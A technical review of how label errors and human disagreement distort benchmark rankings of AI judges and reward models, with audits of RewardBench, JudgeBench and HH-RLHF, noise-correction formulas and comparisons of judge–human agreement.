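All of this depends on β for the human raters, which nobody has measured. Guerdan and colleagues defend a value of 0.3 by pointing to the judges' own values. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small, the two judges that align most closely with the human ratings, have values of 0.32 and 0.44, while the other three are between 0.04 and 0.11. This is weak evidence, because a judge can match human votes without sharing the humans' answer sets. Judge B in the invented example reproduces the human votes exactly even though it never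 accepts both answers.

The choice of comments probably made the result more sensitive to β than it would be on ordinary traffic. For the August version, Guerdan and colleagues selected comments with an agreement level between 0.2 and 0.5. If that level is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, and the cutoff is one half, almost none of the comments count as toxic at β = 0, but at β = 0.3 every comment that more than 29% of raters called toxic does. A judge that rarely flags anything would go from nearly perfect to poor. In the draft, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments.

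An evaluator who has only forced choices can still rank the judges at several values of β, as the software guide suggests. If the same judge comes first at every value, the missing information doesn't matter much for choosing a judge. If the top judge changes, it would be worth asking some raters to tick every reasonable answer, on both clear and ambiguous items.

### Rankings on disputed citations

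The citation benchmark of Leung and colleagues contains real disagreements, though between AI judges rather than people. Its six drafting judges split on 378 of the 1,248 decisions. Many of the splits over relevance concerned sources that were on the right topic but contradicted the claim. The instructions didn't clearly separate relevance from factual support, so the task was underspecified in the way Guerdan and colleagues describe. On the disputed relevance decisions, the drafting judges' rates of agreement with the human reviewer's final label ranged from 38% to 85%.

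On the disputed items, GPT-5-mini's leading F1 on relevance fell from 0.908 to 0.832, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.700 to 0.420. On factual support, GPT-5.4-mini's F1 rose from 0.671 to 0.780, moving it from sixth of eight judges to first.

F1 depends on the share of items that deserve a pass as well as on the judge's error rates, so a judge can score higher on the hardest items without finding them easier. The published scores imply that on the full set GPT-5.4-mini accepted 82% of the supported citations and 14% of the unsupported ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, the leader on that set, accepted 68% and 3%. With those error rates, Claude Opus 4.6 has the higher F1 when 18.4% of citations are supported, as in the full set, but GPT-5.4-mini leads once the share passes about a third. A larger share of supported citations among the disputed items could therefore have changed the leader by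 itself.

The way the disputed items were selected also works against the drafting judges. If Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one of the six drafting judges to get an item wrong, the item counted as disputed and stayed in. But if all six were right, the item dropped out, even when GPT-5.4-mini, which did no drafting, got it wrong. The comparison on disputed items therefore favours judges that did no drafting, while the full set may favour the drafting judges. GPT-5-mini's lead on relevance is more convincing because it was a drafting judge and still kept its lead on the disputed items.

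### Adding errors to the citation labels

We can recover each judge's exact counts on factual support from the published F1, kappa and pass rate, so we can calculate how random label errors would affect the ranking. For the table, we treat the existing labels as correct and flip 10% or 20% of them at random, independently of the judges. We compute the noisy scores from expected counts.

| Judge | Accuracy, original labels | F1, original labels | F1, 10% flipped | F1, 20% flipped |
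|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.7% | 0.750 | 0.580 | 0.456 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.726 | 0.557 | 0.436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88.6% | 0.724 | 0.598 | 0.501 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.9% | 0.710 | 0.560 | 0.450 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.8% | 0.708 | 0.588 | 0.497 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.3% | 0.671 | 0.574 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1% | 0.670 | 0.507 | 0.393 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.4% | 0.649 | 0.493 | 0.384 |

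With 10% of labels flipped, Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first to third by F1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from second to sixth. With 20% flipped, GPT-5.4-mini is second. The flips favour judges that accept more citations. Most citations on this benchmark are unsupported, so random errors create many false "supported" labels, and a lenient judge matches more of them. The accuracy ranking stays the same at both flip rates, as the theory requires. The judges' F1 scores were too close to separate statistically even on the original labels, so these changes in expected rank don't prove that one judge is better.

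Far fewer labeling errors could change the order by accuracy if they matched one judge's mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini made 92 errors on the 624 factual-support decisions and Claude Opus 4.6 made 52. If the reviewer had wrongly passed 20 unsupported citations that GPT-5.4-mini accepted and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected, each judge would appear to have made 72 errors. Those 20 labels are 3.2% of the total, and one more such label would put the less accurate judge ahead.

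## Audits of the labels in judge and reward model benchmarks

The benchmarks that rank judges and reward models contain thousands of items, too many for experts to recheck one by one, so auditors use AI models to flag suspicious labels and then examine only those. Land and Bikel credit Northcutt and colleagues with showing in 2021 that label errors were pervasive in widely used test sets and affected model rankings.

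### Flagging labels that better models reject

Land and Bikel audited 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench test judges and reward models, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. They used answers from 114 models, including six reward models.

Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. On a sound exam question, stronger students choose the official answer more often than weaker ones. If stronger students choose it less often, the official answer may be wrong.

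Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability, θ, from the 16,300 items on which generally better models tended to match the label. They then described each item by a curve:

probability of matching the label = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The weakest models match the label with a probability near c and the strongest with a probability near d. The parameter a sets how steep the curve is, and b is the ability at which it is halfway between c and d. Land and Bikel fitted every item's curve twice, once with d fixed at 1, so that a sufficiently able model always matches the label, and once with d fixed at 0, so that it never does. They flagged an item if the fit with d = 0 was better.

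This method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. As a check, GPT-5.4 read arguments from models on both sides of each item and classified the label as correct, wrong or a matter of taste. Excluding matters of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong. Of all 874 flagged labels, 81% were questionable (wrong or a matter of taste), compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But there were about 18,300 unflagged items, so that 3% amounts to about 550 questionable labels, compared with about 710 among the flagged items. By GPT-5.4's standard, then, the method misses many questionable labels, and they make up closer to 7% of all fitted items.

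GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the panel hardly changed which items looked suspicious, but that doesn't rule out a bias that all strong models share. If they all overrate detailed answers, they will reject some of the same correct labels, and GPT-5.4 will agree with them. Land and Bikel partly guarded against this by reading the roughly 520 most suspicious items themselves.

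Hard questions can also lead the method to flag correct labels. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose expert-written answers Land and Bikel treat as correct. On such questions, weak models guess while strong models choose the same plausible wrong answer, so the curve falls just as it would if the label were wrong.

Simpler ways of flagging label errors can do much worse. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which most of ten models disagreed with the label. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of them and found 238 label errors (23.8%) and 653 false alarms. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) checked, in an appendix, 50 RewardBench items that its ten best models most often got wrong. Three PhD students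 rated each item, and their majority vote matched the benchmark's label on 98%.

Model ability probably explains much of the difference. Disagreement is good evidence against a label only if the disagreeing models are more reliable than the labeler. In Land and Bikel's data, flagging the 200 items that the most models missed had a precision of 73.5%, compared with 91.5% for the 200 that the ten best models missed most. The curve-fitting method's precision on its 100 most suspicious items also fell with fewer models, from 98% with 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

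### Error rates and their causes

The share of flagged items varies more within benchmarks than between them. The overall figures below are calculated from Land and Bikel's counts and exclude items on which all the generative models gave the same answer. Most of those items were easy, so the flagged share of each full benchmark is somewhat lower.

| Benchmark | Flagged overall | Lowest subset | Highest subset |
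|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 10.1% | Safety, 7% | Precise instruction following, 21% |
| JudgeBench | 8.7% | Coding, 3% | Knowledge, 14% |
| RM-Bench | 6.5% | Math, 1–3% | Hardest chat items, 32% |
| RewardBench | 4.0% | Reasoning, under 1% | Chat, 13% |

Land and Bikel found three sources of error, the most common being the rules for constructing items. RM-Bench's hardest chat subset uses terse "correct" responses to test whether a judge prefers style to substance. When the prompt asks how to make escargot, the "correct" response is one sentence and the "incorrect" one is a full recipe. A judge that picks the recipe looks biased towards style, so the subset overstates style bias.

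Automatic checks cause similar errors. One JudgeBench item asks for the answer in bold, and both responses reach the correct answer, 4. One ends by giving the answer as "bold 4". The program that extracted the answers apparently returned the word "bold", so the benchmark marked that response wrong.

Benchmarks also inherit errors from older data sets. A JudgeBench physics question asks how far a hawk's falling prey travels. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the official answer became 198.7 when the problem was converted to multiple choice for an earlier benchmark. JudgeBench copied the error, and neither response in the pair is correct. RM-Bench contains several stylistic versions of each response, so a single mistake can be repeated. Four of its items contain the same misreading of one fraction.

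The remaining flagged items have no single best answer. In one, judges must choose between two reasonable slogans for an environmental charity. Such pairs may be harmless in training data, where noise averages out, but a benchmark is scored as if every label were correct.

Curve fitting can't assess an item that every model gets wrong, so Land and Bikel set aside 27 items whose labels all the generative models had rejected. They read these items and judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other five a matter of taste.

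The way a benchmark combines its subsets can magnify these errors. *RewardBench 2* averages its six subsets equally, whatever their size. In the version Land and Bikel audited, the instruction-following subset had 112 items and the largest subset had 407, so one wrong label in the instruction-following subset affects the final score about 3.6 times as much as one in the largest. The instruction-following subset also had the highest share of flagged labels.

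### Credit for agreeing with wrong labels

Let m be the share of labels that are wrong, a the judge's accuracy on the correctly labelled items, and q the rate at which it agrees with the wrong labels. Then

measured score = (1 − m)a + mq.

On the four preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-8B, a leading reward model, agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had flagged most strongly. Other reward models agreed with 38% of those labels.

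Suppose 5% of labels are wrong. A judge that agrees with 90% of the correct labels and 38% of the wrong ones (a = 0.90, q = 0.38) scores 0.855 + 0.019 = 87.4%. A judge with a = 0.88 and q = 0.78 scores 0.836 + 0.039 = 87.5%. If each item has two responses and one is better, agreeing with a wrong label is a mistake, so the first judge is right 88.6% of the time overall and the second 84.7%. The benchmark therefore ranks the second judge slightly higher even though it is 3.9 points less accurate.

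When a fraction m of the labels is wrong, the wrong labels cancel a lead in a equal to m/(1 − m) times the difference in q. If q differs by 40 points, they cancel a lead of 0.8 points when 2% of labels are wrong, 4.4 points at 10%, and 10 points at 20%. If error rates differ this much between subsets, a reward model could look strong at chat and ordinary at mathematics purely because of the labels.

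Even the ordinary figure of 38% is high. If a judge is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the labels, it should agree with 10% of the wrong labels when there are two responses. When there are four, as in most of RewardBench 2, it should agree with about 3%, because its errors are split among three wrong responses. The excess may mean that reward models in general share some of the labels' mistakes, or that the flagged items are unusually hard or have no clear answer.

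Land and Bikel could not tell whether leaked labels or over-tuning explained the Skywork model's result. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs drawn from public data but have not released them, so outsiders cannot check for overlap. On the science and mathematics tests, the model agreed with flagged labels no more than other models did, so the cause seems specific to preference data. A model could also reproduce wrong labels without having seen them, if it had learned the rule of thumb that produced them.

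Sometimes the source of shared error is known. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decided some of the labels in RewardBench's Chat-Hard subset, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. It also reports that the best models exceed 95% on RewardBench. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score only 97%, so differences among the top models may come largely from how they answer the mislabelled items.

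*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, acknowledges a risk of circularity because Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini produced the scores behind its labels. It also keeps only reports whose scores are within ten points of each other, where small scoring errors are most likely to reverse the order. As a safeguard, three annotators with PhDs ranked the reports independently, discussed their disagreements, and discarded cases they couldn't settle.

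### Can AI arbitrators be trusted?

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's data set of human choices between chatbot replies. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited its test set of 8,552 pairs. They asked a language model how probable each human choice was, then asked again after showing it a similar pair with its human choice. They flagged the label if examples from the 15 most similar pairs changed the probability in an unusual way.

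This flagged 450 pairs. Song and colleagues matched each with the similar pair that contradicted it most and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether either label was objectively wrong. In one confirmed error, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive, and the label favours a reply that suggests trying it out first.

Using Gemini as the arbitrator, Song and colleagues confirmed 191 errors, or 2.2% of the test set. They then ran the same pairs through Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. The count fell to 118 when they required at least two of the three models to agree that a label was wrong, and to 38 when they required all three. An evaluator who removed wrong labels would therefore remove about five times as many under the loosest rule as under the strictest.

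The arbitrators agreed only a little more than chance would predict. They found an error in 38%, 35% and 25% of the pairs. If they had guessed independently at those rates, any two would have agreed on 53–57% of pairs and all three on 33%. In fact, any two agreed on 60–68% and all three on 48%. By this calculation, the kappa between any two arbitrators is at most about 0.31. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in strictness, but the calculation already allows for those differences by using each arbitrator's own rate.

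Gemini marked 31.5% of the flagged labels as wrong, but also 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. If the random rate held across the whole test set, Gemini would mark about 1,570 labels as wrong, eight times as many as the audit found. Either the audit missed most of the errors, or Gemini marks many defensible choices as wrong.

Song and colleagues also asked three other models to choose between the replies. These models rejected the human choice on 73–83% of the errors that Gemini had confirmed and on 87–95% of the 38 unanimous errors. But they also rejected 53–61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared. Their agreement with the arbitrators could mean that the labels are wrong or, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, that language models share preferences that differ from the raters'.

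More AI opinions may not settle the question. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that pooling a judge's repeated answers adds little when the errors are correlated. Using models from three companies, as Song and colleagues did, should help more, but it can't remove a preference that all three share. If that preference leads arbitrators to wrongly overturn labels, judges that share it will gain credit through the same formula as before.

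Human raters would be a more independent check, but they disagree about these pairs too. In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people recruited online matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. The data set's researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. If the target is the share of people who prefer a reply, a choice that most people would reject may still be a valid vote. Collecting new votes from many people on the 450 flagged pairs would show which choices almost nobody agrees with.

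### Rankings on corrected labels

The clearest test of how much label errors matter is to score the same judges again on better labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verifying the Verifiers* for AI judges that check whether a document supports a statement. They took 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks and flagged those on which at least one of four language models contradicted the label and three AI judges approved of that model's reasoning. Two researchers then read each of the 344 flagged items. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the full set) and 159 ambiguous items (9.1%), and judged the model wrong on the remaining 68.

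They then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items, and ranked nine other models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Judge | F1 before | Rank before | F1 after | Rank after | F1 on ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 | 9.4 |
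| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second to fifth, and the three models below it each rose one place. The other five models kept their ranks. Only three of the 36 pairs changed order, and the models in those pairs had started within four points of each other.

MiniCheck led o1 by 0.7 points before the ambiguous items were removed and the wrong labels corrected, and trailed it by 4.2 points afterward, a change of 4.9 points. If we treat F1 as accuracy, removing the items accounts for about 2.1 points of that change and correcting the labels for about 2.8. By the same approximation, MiniCheck had agreed with the wrong labels about 19 percentage points more often than o1.

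The way items were selected may exaggerate the swing. An item could count as wrong or ambiguous only if at least one of four large language models had contradicted its label, so wrong labels that all four accepted stayed in the test. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but they kept related models such as o1, which comes from the same developer as two of the four, GPT-4o and o3-mini. o1 would tend to reject the same labels as those two, which would explain why it scored 9.4 on the ambiguous items, far below chance. Removing those items therefore helped o1 more than MiniCheck. Rereading a random sample of unflagged items would show how many errors the four models missed.

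In the HaluEval comparison described earlier, replacing 28 of 240 labels also changed the order, putting GPT-6 Astra ahead of JEV. Song and colleagues changed a much smaller share of labels and found no change in order. They trained a model on each of four versions of the HH-RLHF training data, the original and three cleaned in different ways, and tested how often each model favoured the chosen reply.

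| Test labels | Uncleaned | Errors deleted | All flagged pairs deleted | Errors flipped or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.45% | 68.76% | 68.79% | 68.96% |
| 191 errors removed | 69.19% | 69.53% | 69.67% | 69.76% |
| Errors corrected or removed | 69.18% | 69.57% | 69.71% | 69.77% |

The order is the same in every row, but the differences are tiny. When Song and colleagues retrained the last version with a different random seed and an earlier build of the training software, it came third on all three sets of labels. Changing the training run therefore affected the ranking more than repairing the test labels did.

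Pairwise accuracy may also be too insensitive to distinguish such models. When Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, flipping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected replies was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for one reward model and 33% for another.

An audit that checks only one judge's mistakes can give that judge a false lead over others. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a model that detects harmful prompts, reports an audit of 1,420 benchmark items on which the model disagreed with the label. It attributes 731 of the disagreements (51.5%) to wrong labels and 648 to the model, and calls the other 41 controversial. Most of the wrong labels marked harmless prompts as harmful. The paper describes the corrected scores as a conservative lower bound, partly because the audit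 didn't cover every disagreement. But the audit also left out the items on which the model agreed with the label, and both may be wrong on some of those.

Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Both judges score 86%. If an auditor corrects only the wrong labels that the first judge contradicts, the first judge's score rises to 90.5% and the second's to 89.6%. If only the first judge is rescored on the corrected labels, its false lead is 4.5 points.

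*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured a similar effect in image recognition, using ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that models often get wrong. Accepting newly identified correct answers as well as the old labels raised the accuracy of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. A stricter method accepted only labels from an independent relabelling and used only pictures with at least one valid answer. On those pictures, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong but lost credit for 13% of those previously marked right. The corrections changed the models' ranking less than their accuracy.

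Correcting labels is also not enough to make a ranking reliable. Berriche and colleagues kept the questions and labels of eight cybersecurity benchmarks and standardised only the prompts, answer extraction and scoring. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

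## How much apparent unreliability comes from the labels

Suppose two raters give the same yes/no answer on 68% of a benchmark's items, and an AI judge matches one of the raters on 74%. The judge's apparent error rate is 26%, but some of those mismatches must be the rater's mistakes. We can estimate how many from how often the two raters agree.

### Undoing the shrinkage

If raters err independently, each with probability ε, they agree on a share A = (1 − ε)² + ε² of items. When they do better than chance, it follows that

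1 − 2ε = √(2A − 1).

Agreement of 68% therefore means that ε is 0.2. A judge that scores 74% then has a true accuracy of (0.74 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) = (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%. The rater alone is wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of items, and the judge alone on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so more than two-thirds of their disagreements are the rater's mistakes.

A judge as accurate as a rater would match a rater's labels on 68% of items, and a perfect judge would match them on 80%. This is why researchers often compare human–judge agreement with human–human agreement. If all errors are independent, a judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other is more accurate than a typical person.

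### The same correction for correlations

Graded ratings need a different correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. Suppose each rating is the response's true quality plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to both the true quality and the judge's scores. The noise then lowers the correlation, as it did for volatility forecasts scored against squared returns. Let R be the reliability of the ratings, meaning the share of their variance that comes from true quality. Two equally noisy ratings correlate at R, and

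correlation with true quality = correlation with ratings / √R.

The yes/no example gives the same result. When yes and no are equally common, the correlation between two sets of answers is twice their agreement minus one, which is 0.36 between the two raters and 0.48 between the judge and a rater. The corrected correlation is 0.48/√0.36 = 0.80, which corresponds to 90% accuracy.

If all the judges grade the same items, the correction divides each judge's correlation by the same √R, so it raises the correlations without changing the ranking. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the full formula, which divides by the square root of the product of the labels' reliability and the judge's. For an AI judge, it usually makes sense to correct only for the labels, because dividing by the judge's own reliability would also remove the penalty for its inconsistency.

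The correction is imprecise when R is low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. It split the raters at random into halves, whose averages correlated at only 0.049. That implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full averages, so even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.30. An observed correlation of 0.20 would become 0.66 after correction. But the interval for the split-half correlation ran from 0.010 to 0.087, so the corrected figure could be as low as 0.50 or as high as 1.42, which exceeds the maximum possible correlation of 1.

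Reliability also depends on how much the items differ, so an evaluator can't reuse R from another benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that got 4.72% of checklist verdicts wrong. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how widely the responses varied in quality.

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes two limits that can serve as the "human ceiling": the correlation a typical rater reaches with the other raters' average, and the correlation a noiseless judge could reach. The two differed widely in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), where 80 people rated the fluency of language learners. Their average was so reliable that a perfect scorer could reach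 a correlation of 0.99 with it, but a typical rater reached only about 0.6. A judge at 0.75 would beat the typical rater but still make many errors that label noise couldn't explain.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the raters' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the judge's. These assumptions fail in opposite directions.

If the judge repeats the raters' mistakes, its corrected accuracy is too high, as when a judge that was right 80% of the time came out at 90%. If the raters share mistakes with each other but not with the judge, its corrected accuracy is too low. In the earlier example, where two raters' errors had a correlation of 0.21, the evaluator estimated ε at 14.8% instead of 20%. With that estimate, the judge that is right 90% of the time would come out at 84%. It would also appear slightly worse than a rater, because it matches a rater on 74%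 of items while the raters match each other on 74.7%.

If the judge and both raters are each right 80% of the time and share mistakes to that same degree, the corrected figure is 85%, which overstates the accuracy of the judge and the raters. A shared preference for long answers would have this effect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that AI judges' scores correlated with response length at 0.21 to 0.25 within items on public benchmarks. If raters like length too, Spearman's formula counts the shared preference as true quality.

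When people differ in taste, there is no hidden right answer to recover. Suppose people split 60–40 on every item. Two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time, so the formula gives ε = 0.4, treating the minority's preferences as mistakes. Corrected accuracy then measures how often a judge picks the more popular answer, so a judge that always does so scores 100%, although it matches a random person 60% of the time.

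Even this reading fails if the split varies from item to item. Suppose people are unanimous on half the items and split evenly on the rest. Two people then agree 75% of the time, and no judge can match a randomly chosen person more often than that. The formula would still give the best possible judge a corrected accuracy of 85%.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) avoids the problem by making the whole distribution of human answers the target, so a judge that correctly predicts a split makes no error. Lail asked a judge to predict how 100 annotators had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Two sets of 50 annotators differed by an average of 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the judge's predictions were off by about three times as much. The limited number of annotators therefore explains only a small part of the judge's error, and their real disagreement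 explains none of it, because the judge was asked to predict that disagreement.

### How noisy labels can flatter a judge

Label noise lowers a judge's measured accuracy, but it can also make the judge look as good as a person. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Beyond Correlation* with a simple case. When two people disagree on a yes/no question, any third label must match one of them. On such questions, a coin flip therefore agrees with each person half the time, while the two people never agree with each other. In simulations with many disputed items, random labels appeared to agree with people better than people agreed among themselves.

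Elangovan and colleagues recommend stratifying, or reporting results separately for items people agreed on and items they didn't. The table shows their results for Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people labelled each pair. The first two columns of results use Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts agreement for chance much as kappa does.

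| Items | Alpha, people with each other | Alpha, judge with human majority | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Overall, the judge seems to do slightly better than a person, but it does better only on the disputed items. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the judge appears to match people largely because the labels are noisy.

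However, the comparison within each row isn't entirely fair. The second row favors people, who agree perfectly there because the researchers selected items on which all five agreed. A sixth person wouldn't match those five every time either. The first row favors the judge, because it compares the judge with a majority but people with each other. If raters are each wrong 20% of the time, a judge no better than a rater matches a majority of five on 76.5% of items, while raters match each other on only 68%. A fairer test would compare both the judge and a held-out person with the same majority.

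The unanimous items are still useful because their labels are the least likely to be wrong. The judge contradicted 11% of these labels, and these disagreements make up about a third of its mismatches with the majority. On SNLI, a similar data set, it contradicted 20% of the unanimous labels, which make up almost half of its mismatches. Unless all five people made the same mistake, the judge was wrong in these cases. In the remaining mismatches, either the judge or the label could be wrong.

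Like kappa, alpha can be misleadingly low when almost all the labels are the same. In 26 MT-Bench comparisons between two chatbots, people were unanimous each time and preferred the same chatbot in 92% of the comparisons. GPT-4 matched their choice 85% of the time, but its alpha was −0.05.

Some of a judge's failures are visible even when the labels are noisy. Three experts rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and their median rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. Mistral Large hardly ever gave a 5 and never gave a 1. Random errors in the experts' ratings wouldn't explain why a judge avoids the ends of the scale.

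### Comparing judges with people on the same task

Recent studies differ widely on how much of the gap between AI judges and people could come from the labels. The table includes two judge tests from Yang and colleagues and one from Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026).

| Study | Measure | People with people | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Social Pressure* | kappa | 0.395 | 0.405–0.469 |
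| Yang and colleagues, Judge's Verdict data | kappa | 0.562 | 0.620 |
| Yang and colleagues, PandaLM data | kappa | 0.920 | 0.753 |
| Tiwari | correlation | 0.967 | 0.275 and 0.340 |

Ambiguity could explain most of the gap in *Beyond Social Pressure*, as the paper suggests, but only 30 of its items had two human labels. The two people gave the same yes/no label on 70% of those items (95% interval roughly 54% to 86%). By the formula above, that range is consistent with anything from 7% to 37% of labels being wrong. A useful correction would need hundreds of items labelled by two people.

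Yang and colleagues found that on the Judge's Verdict data, the best judge agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. On PandaLM, people agreed with one another much more than the best judge agreed with them, so label noise can't account for most of the judge's shortfall. But Yang and colleagues had removed the PandaLM items on which the majority chose a tie, which probably made people look more consistent than they would on the full set.

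In Tiwari's study, nine people rated 300 responses from a small GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100. The average of their ratings had a reliability of 0.996, so Spearman's correction raises the better judge's correlation only from 0.340 to 0.341. Both judges were small open models, and one rated responses 23 points too high on average. Such close agreement among people is unusual for open-ended answers, and could partly reflect a shared rating habit that the correction wouldn't account for. If it doesn't, the judges' own errors explain nearly all of the gap between their correlations and a perfect correlation.

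*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) collected five human labels for each of about 30,000 AI-written conversation turns. The average kappa between people was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. AI judges that gave yes/no answers matched the most common human label 75.5% of the time when only two people chose it, 80% when three or four did, and 93% when all five did. For judges that used a rating scale, the figures were 34%, 38% and 63%.

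The rise from 75.5% to 93% overstates the effect of label noise, because unanimous items are also easier. People agreed most on two kinds of control items, random replies and close paraphrases of the human reply, which should also be easy for a judge. The rating-scale judges' 37% miss rate on unanimous turns is more informative because it points to a problem with the judges or the scale.

The same ambiguity appears in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), where two AI judges labelled how chatbots respond to disagreement. Both judges were almost perfect at recognising apologies. They did worst at labelling what happened to the disputed claim, with kappas of 0.52 and 0.40, and the two human annotators also agreed least on that category. The low kappas could be due to poor labels or to a question that is hard for everyone.

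A second trained person is a useful benchmark for an AI judge, because noise in the reference ratings affects both. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared AI judges with two trained raters on four sets of English essays, and the judges were less accurate than a second rater on three of the four sets. The judges also differed more in how harshly they graded, with a standard deviation of severity 8 to 15 times that of trained raters. Label noise can't explain this spread, because the judges graded the same essays and differed from one another.

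### Errors on tasks with checkable answers

Tasks with checkable answers leave less room for label error. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) measured how often a majority vote of AI judges contradicted the label on five benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, a panel of 17 judges contradicted 23% of the labels. Even if 5% of all the MMLU labels were wrong, independently of the panel's errors, the panel's true error rate would still be about 20%.

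On Chatbot Arena, where the labels are people's preferences, a panel of 17 judges contradicted 34% of the labels. If the panel were as accurate there as on MMLU, flipping about 21% of the labels would produce the difference. But the two tasks may not be equally hard. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can spot failures to follow instructions, a panel of five contradicted 37% of the labels, even though they depend much less on taste than Chatbot Arena's. The 19% error rate on HaluEval is harder to interpret because reviewers found wrong labels there in the comparison of JEV and GPT-6 Astra.

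Zhu eliminated label error by building each answer from a known selection of ten checklist points, which determined the correct verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing points and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those present. Of its 85 errors, 25 were on five of the 130 checklist lines. Rewording those lines could probably fix some of these errors, so some of a judge's apparent unreliability may come from its instructions.

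### What labels can't explain

Comparing a judge with itself requires no labels, so label error can't cause any inconsistency this reveals. If one of two responses is objectively better and the judge changes its choice when an evaluator swaps their order, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. Its average error rate over both orders is therefore at least half the rate at which its verdicts change.

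Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two responses changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts on LLMBar and 32% of those of Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. When a verdict changes, either the original or the new one must be wrong, so the models' error rates are at least half these figures, or 7.4% and 16%. This check detects only inconsistent verdicts, so it can miss most of a judge's mistakes. Qwen3-1.7B's actual error rate was 54%.

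Judges can also change their verdicts on identical inputs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on the same items, with the model version fixed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5%, concentrated on a small set of close calls. These flips mostly averaged out over a whole benchmark, and the top groups in its rankings contained the same models in all ten runs. Two Claude Sonnet judges were less stable, and their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

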